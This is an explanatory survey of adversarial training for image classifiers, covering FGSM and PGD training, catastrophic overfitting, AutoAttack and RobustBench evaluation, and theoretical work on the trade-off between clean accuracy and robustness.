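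Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM and added a random start. Their method shifts each pixel by a random amount within the budget, takes one step of 1.25ε, and clips the result. Each batch needs two gradient computations, one for the images and one for the weights. They also borrowed two techniques from fast-training competitions: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and arithmetic at half the usual precision. With these changes, a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD in about six minutes of training.

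Most of the speed-up from 83 hours came from the tricks and the smaller network. With both in place, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Switching to FGSM accounts for a factor of less than three in the total speed-up of almost 800.

The longer runs show what that factor of three cost, and how fragile the method was:

| Training attack (ε = 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
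|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described their method as just as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported, but falls 4.6 points short of Wong and colleagues' own PGD run. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the two methods were much closer, at 88.8% and 89.9%. For small MNIST networks and ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy, without relying on an attack, and found 96.8% for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD. Gradient masking cannot inflate an exact calculation, so single-step training can produce real robustness.

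### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with FGSM at first becomes moderately robust. Then, within one or two passes over the training data (epochs), its accuracy under PGD drops to zero, though it still classifies FGSM examples correctly. Wong and colleagues suggested running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopping training when accuracy first drops suddenly. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

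Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one collapse in detail. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the two attacks had produced almost equal losses, and the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point had pointed in similar directions. After the collapse, the gradients no longer did. Tramèr and colleagues had already described this gradient masking, but here it appeared suddenly in a network that had been robust shortly before.

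Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it gave the network more varied examples. FGSM always shifts each pixel by the full ε, so the network might become robust only to shifts of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to full-size shifts. PGD training still reached 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction, so variety was not essential.

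Their explanation is that a random start makes the average change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as the random-start version, 45.4% against 45.6%, when both used early stopping. I would expect this kind of remedy to fail at larger budgets, and it did. With the recommended step size, random starts worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% at 10/255.

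Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed adding a penalty to the loss when the gradients at nearby points differ. This prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but computing the penalty requires extra gradients.

None of this explains why training does not recover once a network has collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights over recent batches stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, so it does almost nothing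 to move them back toward the robust average.

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on a held-out set of images. This works when combined with extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with those terms alone, and none did with the resets added. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the network overfitting to the attack's pattern, as it would to a backdoor's hidden trigger. The two explanations may be compatible, since Pan's concerns how the weights move and the 2026 paper's concerns what the network has learned.

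In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same network, running each three times. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% robust accuracy and 82.4% clean accuracy in 7,027 seconds. The best single-step method, which also penalises differences between outputs on clean and altered images, reached 50.1% robust accuracy and 81.0% clean accuracy in 2,937 seconds. Random-start FGSM averaged 43.1% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, even though Pan and Yao kept the most robust checkpoint from each run. Pan's method with resets reached 50.45% in about half the training time of PGD.

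## The 2019 evaluation checklist and the retesting of published defences

The FGSM-trained network that was 95.1% accurate under one attack and 0.0% under another was not unusual for its time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had been claimed to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven worked only because they made gradients useless to the attacker, for example by randomising the input. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and a variant that reused adversarial examples from an earlier network kept 15% at half that budget.

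A year later, Carlini and eight colleagues, who had built many of the best-known attacks and defences, wrote a guide to testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The guide contains no experiment on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, though papers often cite it on that subject. Its writers only advise researchers to report clean accuracy and explain when a loss of it matters.

### When is a loss of clean accuracy worth it?

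"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" argues that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm. It gives no numbers, but the calculation that gave the 14% threshold for the two invented classifiers can be used for any pair of networks.

Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points. Attackers alter a share p of the inputs, and an error on an altered input costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The adversarially trained model then has the lower total cost when

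$$p > \frac{a}{a + k\,b}$$

For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training raises the error rate on clean images by 7.9 percentage points (a) and lowers it on attacked images by 42.3 points (b). If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces the total harm when more than 7.9/50.2, or about 15.7%, of images are attacked. At that threshold, 157 of every 1,000 images are attacked, and the adversarially trained network makes about 67 more errors on the 843 clean images and about 66 fewer on the attacked ones. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 1.8%. If it is a tenth as harmful, the threshold rises to 65%, and few systems face attacks that often.

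The formula treats p as fixed, although attackers may try more often once they learn that a model is easy to mislead. It also assumes that every attacker has full access to the network and uses the whole budget of 8/255. Weaker attackers would change b.

The bigger problem is that b may be wrong. The FGSM-trained network lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy but gained 62.4 points under FGSM attack, so by that test it would seem worth using once attackers alter 7.3% of inputs. Under PGD, however, it did slightly worse than the normally trained network. It was then worse on both clean and attacked images, so no value of p could justify using it.

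### Four checks that matter for adversarial training

Most of the guide is a checklist for catching such mistakes. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of published evaluations it would have corrected. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, had not met them all.

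The most important item is to run adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers tuned the standard attacks on earlier models, so a new defence may stop them without being robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but Athalye and colleagues showed that it is often accurate enough for the attack to succeed.

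By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included an adaptive attack. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used only known techniques to lower the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined. A common mistake in the defence papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps abruptly and its gradient is valid only very close to the image. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy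 fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding the defence had destroyed the robustness it was supposed to increase. The attack used in training probably also failed to find real adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

Testing with attacks not used in training reveals when a network has learned to resist only one search procedure, as the FGSM-trained networks had. The new attacks have to be substantially different. Carlini and colleagues point out that an older multi-step version of FGSM is almost the same as PGD without the random start, so running both adds little.

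Gradient-free attacks, which search for harmful changes using only the network's outputs, reveal gradient masking. If such an attack finds more errors than a gradient-based one, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with another k-Winners-Take-All network, which had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The best gradient-based attack in a standard set reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, while Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 20.4%. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. However, a network that gives random outputs can defeat gradient-free attacks. They are also slow, sometimes needing more than 100,000 queries.

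The fourth check is to plot accuracy against ε. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, until it is no better than guessing at budgets large enough to turn every image grey. If the curve levels off above that point, the attack is failing. One of the thirteen defences, a classifier built on generative models, showed this sign in its own paper, where attacks with ε = 0.5 on MNIST did not bring accuracy to zero. At ε = 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to below 50% just by trying a few thousand random changes. The curve also shows how far robustness extends beyond the training budget. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy drops sharply soon after ε = 0.3, the budget used in training.

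These checks apply to other kinds of data too, though studies of adversarially trained DNA models have tested them much less thoroughly.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They thought the missing piece was a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

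1. Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves the step size when progress slows, continuing from the best point found so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

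An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks.

The second attack needs a new loss because cross-entropy can fail when a network's scores are large. Suppose a network gives three labels scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first label is correct. The probability of the correct label is then about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero and PGD stops. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides out the scale:

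$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss is positive when the network's answer is wrong.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adjusting the step size did. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.8%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with cross-entropy and to 48.5% with the new loss, even without targeting particular labels.

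### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

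The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 |
| FGSM training with random start | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% | 2.9 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 86.1% | 46.2% | 41.5% | 4.7 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
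| "Sensible" adversarial training | 91.5% | 57.2% | 34.2% | 23.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 40.0 |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 32.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% | 15.2 |

Adversarial training in its ordinary forms kept about nine-tenths of its published accuracy under attack. The last two defences kept almost none and were no more robust than a normally trained network. The three in between, which make their training examples in less usual ways, kept roughly 40% to 60%, so a defence described as adversarial training may still be much less robust than published. For the bilateral network, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 69.6% with cross-entropy and to 29.7% with the new loss. A test with ordinary PGD alone would have missed most of the network's errors.

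In the retest, robust accuracy at this budget fell by at least 15 points for all seven CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracy above 89.9%. Some of them had seemed to be highly robust with little loss of clean accuracy. The bilateral network's published figures were better than those of PGD training for both clean and robust accuracy, so on those figures there was no reason to choose PGD training. With the AutoAttack figures, the bilateral network makes fewer errors than PGD training only when attackers alter less than about 25% of inputs. Later work with more data and larger networks achieved both high clean accuracy and much better robustness.

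Defences that use randomness did worse. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack by averaging gradients over 20 runs, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests. One of these defences added randomised preprocessing to adversarial training. Its reported accuracy was 52.8%, but the retest gave 26.3%, well below PGD training alone. The preprocessing seems to have reduced robustness, as with k-Winners-Take-All.

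The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD is the best evidence that the gains from adversarial training are real. They measured 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and the RobustBench leaderboard listed 44.0% for the published network in April 2026. Many researchers had tried new attacks on it by then because it was a standard target. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

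### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench grew out of Croce and Hein's retest. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of relying on the developers' figures. Developers have to publish a paper describing the method and share the trained weights. Developers who don't share the weights can get a temporary listing by running AutoAttack themselves, but the maintainers mark the result as unverified.

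The maintainers accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works well on them. The rules make the ranking more trustworthy but exclude some defences that may be good.

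Another risk of a fixed test is that developers can come to design defences to pass it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace adaptive attacks, since no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences they tested. RobustBench's maintainers agree that adaptive attacks cannot be standardised, and treat them as a complement to AutoAttack. They invite outsiders to attack the listed models, and they publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each. They also flag a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run.

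Retesting has changed the ranking at the top. One CIFAR-10 model had 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest on the list. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, and an attack that approximated the gradient of that operation lowered its accuracy to 73.1%, which puts it second. Another model is built on top of an existing robust network, and adversarial examples made against the original network lowered the new model's accuracy from 71.3% to 64.2%. Papers do not always use the lower figures. Bunzel, for example, names the first model as the most robust, with 75.28%.

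### Testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is now the usual test for image classifiers. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) both describe it as the standard. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy as standard too. So authors mostly follow the 2019 advice on clean accuracy, but they still tend to leave out the normally trained baseline.

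Many researchers run a reduced version to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used 2,500 CIFAR-10 test images (a quarter of the set) and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its figures were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. That is a small error, but with 2,500 images and 50% accuracy, the sampling error alone is about one point. Leaving out FAB was reasonable for the paper's models, where it found few errors, but would have been a mistake for the bilateral network, on which FAB was the strongest of the four attacks in 2020.

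*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images at several values of ε. This is closer to the curve that Carlini and colleagues asked for, but leaderboards still rank models at a single value of ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε under ℓ2 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. A model that does best at 8/255 may therefore not do best against smaller or larger changes.

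Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models over their whole curves, according to how far each model falls short of the best one at every ε. They estimate the curves with a set of attacks that look for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify each image. They tested this set on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. It did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of them under ℓ2 and on up to ten under ℓ∞, so AutoAttack is not the strongest available test for every model.

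Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives under this testing, but it has limits besides reducing clean accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

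## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict: a two-signal example and the TRADES loss

PGD training made Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network far more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. This drop might come from the training method, the network, the amount of data or the task itself. If it comes from the task, a better method cannot remove it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task where robustness necessarily lowers clean accuracy.

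### One strong signal and 10,000 weak ones

In the example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong signal and many weak ones. The strong signal equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak signal is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below when it is −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak signals and these means are 0.03 and −0.03. The sign of each weak signal then matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

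Averaging them works much better because the random parts mostly cancel. The average still has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every signal by up to 0.06. This is much smaller than the random variation in each signal, but the attacker shifts them all in the same direction. When the label is +1, the mean of the average drops from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong signal is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

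| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when each signal can change by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak signals | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong signal only | 95% | 95% |

Accuracy and robustness conflict here only if the attacker's budget is large enough. If the attacker can change each signal by only 0.01, the average is still right 97.7% of the time, so there is no reason to switch to the strong signal. At 0.02, the average is right only 84.1% of the time under attack, and the strong signal is safer.

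Adversarial training also leads a linear classifier to ignore the weak signals and rely on the strong one. Each unit of weight on a weak signal raises the average margin by 0.03 but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06, so training reduces that weight to zero. A unit of weight on the strong signal raises the margin by 0.90, and the attacker can still lower it by only 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with slightly stronger weak signals (a mean of at least 0.04 if there are 10,000). With normal training, the classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while with adversarial training it has 95% for both.

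### Why no classifier can have both

A cleverer classifier might be expected to combine the 99.9% with the 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. Let p be the probability that the strong signal is right, and let the budget be at least twice the mean of the weak signals. Then any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

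For p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% (δ = 0.01) therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the cap is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong signal.

The proof uses an attack that shifts every weak signal by twice its mean towards the wrong label. The weak signals then look exactly like those of an unaltered input with the opposite label, so no classifier can detect the attack from them. The strong and weak signals point to different labels in 5% of clean inputs, where the strong signal is wrong, and in 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong signal is right.

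Let s be the share of these disagreements in which the classifier follows the strong signal. Let u be the share of the other cases, where all the signals agree, in which it goes against them. Then

$$\text{clean error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,s, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)\,u + p\,s$$

When the two signals disagree, always following the strong one adds 5 points of clean error and 95 points of accuracy under attack. When they agree, always going against them adds 95 points of clean error and only 5 points of accuracy under attack. The best classifier therefore never goes against signals that agree (u = 0), and its accuracy under attack is 19 times its clean error. If its clean error is limited to 1%, it can follow the strong signal in at most a fifth of disagreements, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

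This argument does not depend on how the classifier learned, so it holds for any network and any amount of data. It does not show that photographs are like the two-signal task. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with normal training to 89.6% with adversarial training at ε = 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing clean images into each batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. The theory predicts that clean accuracy falls as ε grows, because a larger ε should rule out more signals, but other explanations predict the same fall.

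A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s gave more direct evidence, because its weights are easy to inspect. Normal training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold set by ε.

### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for weak signals of this kind in photographs. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, robust if it still does after the worst allowed change to the image, and non-robust if it is useful but not robust. In the two-signal task, each weak signal is non-robust because an attack moves its average agreement with the label from 0.03 to −0.03, while the strong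 signal is robust because its agreement only falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a wrong class, and used PGD to alter the image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the wrong class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

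When Ilyas and colleagues picked the wrong classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they always used the next class in the list as the new label. A network that learned what people see in those images would misclassify nearly every test photograph, but this one got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. When the researchers repeated the stricter version with changes made against an adversarially trained network, test accuracy was only 5.8%.

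In a second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated photograph until the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. They labelled the adjusted photograph with the training image's class and trained a new network on these photographs in the normal way. The budgets in the table are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

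| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, normal training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, normal training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from a normal network, normal training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was never trained on adversarial examples, yet it became moderately robust. Some of the vulnerability of ordinary networks must therefore come from their training data, not only from the training method.

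These experiments show that photographs contain useful features that small changes can reverse, but they do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

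The experiments also don't show that a network has to lose accuracy when it ignores non-robust features, since the robust ones might be enough. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional task in which normal training uses a non-robust feature that it doesn't need. Adversarial training on the same task finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### TRADES

If there is a conflict, a developer needs some way to choose between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

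$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. In the invented evaluation of 1,000 images, the adversarially trained classifier has a clean error of 13.0% and a boundary error of 34.8%, which add up to 47.8%. The normally trained classifier has a clean error of 5.0% and a boundary error of 91.2%. The equation is true of every classifier by definition, so it doesn't prove that reducing one error must increase the other.

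Zhang and colleagues showed that a conflict is possible using inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong 50% of the time, with or without an attack. This example is a less convincing model of photographs than the two-signal task, because an input moved into the next stripe belongs to the other class.

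Their training method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each part of the error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) is its output for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, which does not use the correct label, is large when an allowed change to the image can move the output far from f(x). Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. When β is near zero, TRADES is almost the same as normal training, while a very large β favours a network that gives every input the same output.

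Suppose there are two possible labels. One network gives the correct label a probability of 90% on a clean image and 50% on the worst altered version. A second network gives it 70% and 60%. With cross-entropy as L, the first network has the lower total loss at β = 1 (0.80 against 0.99), but the second has the lower loss at β = 6 (4.15 against 4.26).

The training loop finds x′ with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did, but the search can't start at the clean image because the two outputs are identical there, which makes the gradient of the second term zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before taking ten PGD steps.

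Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each additional point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18.2 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases accuracy under attack by only 6.0 points and reduces clean accuracy by another 5.3. If all errors are equally harmful, the first increase in β reduces total errors when attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs, and the second only when they alter more than about 47%.

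On a wide network, TRADES with β = 1 gave 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under PGD, and β = 6 gave 84.9% and 56.6%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 47.0% under the same attack, so TRADES with β = 1 was better on both measures. The PGD figures predate AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The table shows results for one method with one network and one dataset. Other methods may do better, as the improvement over PGD training indicates.

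### Are the image classes too close together?

In the striped example, robustness and accuracy conflict because inputs with different labels are close together relative to the size of the perturbation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020) checked whether this happens in real image datasets by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

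| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

They left out a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by about 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value. If an attacker moved both images eight levels towards each other, they would still differ by about 38 levels in that value.

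Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the budget is at most r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change of size r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so the correct class is still at least as close as any other. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They objected that the classes in the two-signal task overlap, because its random signals are unbounded, and that the theorem about it needs a budget of at least twice the weak signals' mean.

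This argument shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets, but it is much weaker evidence about new images. A sample from the two-signal task would pass the same distance test, yet no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Two inputs with different labels typically differ by more than 1 in many of their 10,000 weak signals, and by much more in a few. Even in a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would usually be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06.

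The distance rule works perfectly only if the classifier has the location of every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy beyond the datasets unless those datasets represent the whole population of images well.

Human vision is better evidence that the two goals are compatible. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers choose budgets small enough that people hardly notice the changes, so a person is a classifier that is both robust and accurate. In the two-signal task, by contrast, the attack erases the information in the weak signals, and no observer could recover it. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and replied that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because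 they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network could lose some of its accuracy in becoming as robust as a person.

Yang and colleagues also found that, in practice, the drop in accuracy came mainly from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, a gap of 16.3 points. With normal training, the gap was 6.2 points. On attacked images, the PGD-trained network's gap was 49.9 points.

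With β = 3 on SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Normal training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so a smaller gap of 2.6 points remained. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robustness.

### The case that limited data causes the cost

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one. When the inputs of two classes scatter randomly around opposite centres, a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy in the paper's setting. Robustness to a fixed ε under ℓ∞ requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the learning method.

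Suppose an input has 10,000 values, the class centres have entries of +1 or −1, and each value varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one example as its weights. Its clean accuracy is above 99.9%, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels across the 10,000 values. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.25 can exploit the noise in every weight, which reduces accuracy to about 47%. Averaging four examples instead reduces the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under the same attack to above 99.9%.

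The result explains why robust accuracy can be low when clean accuracy is high. It doesn't explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the classifier in this example stays just as accurate on clean inputs when it becomes robust. Schmidt and colleagues found that on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

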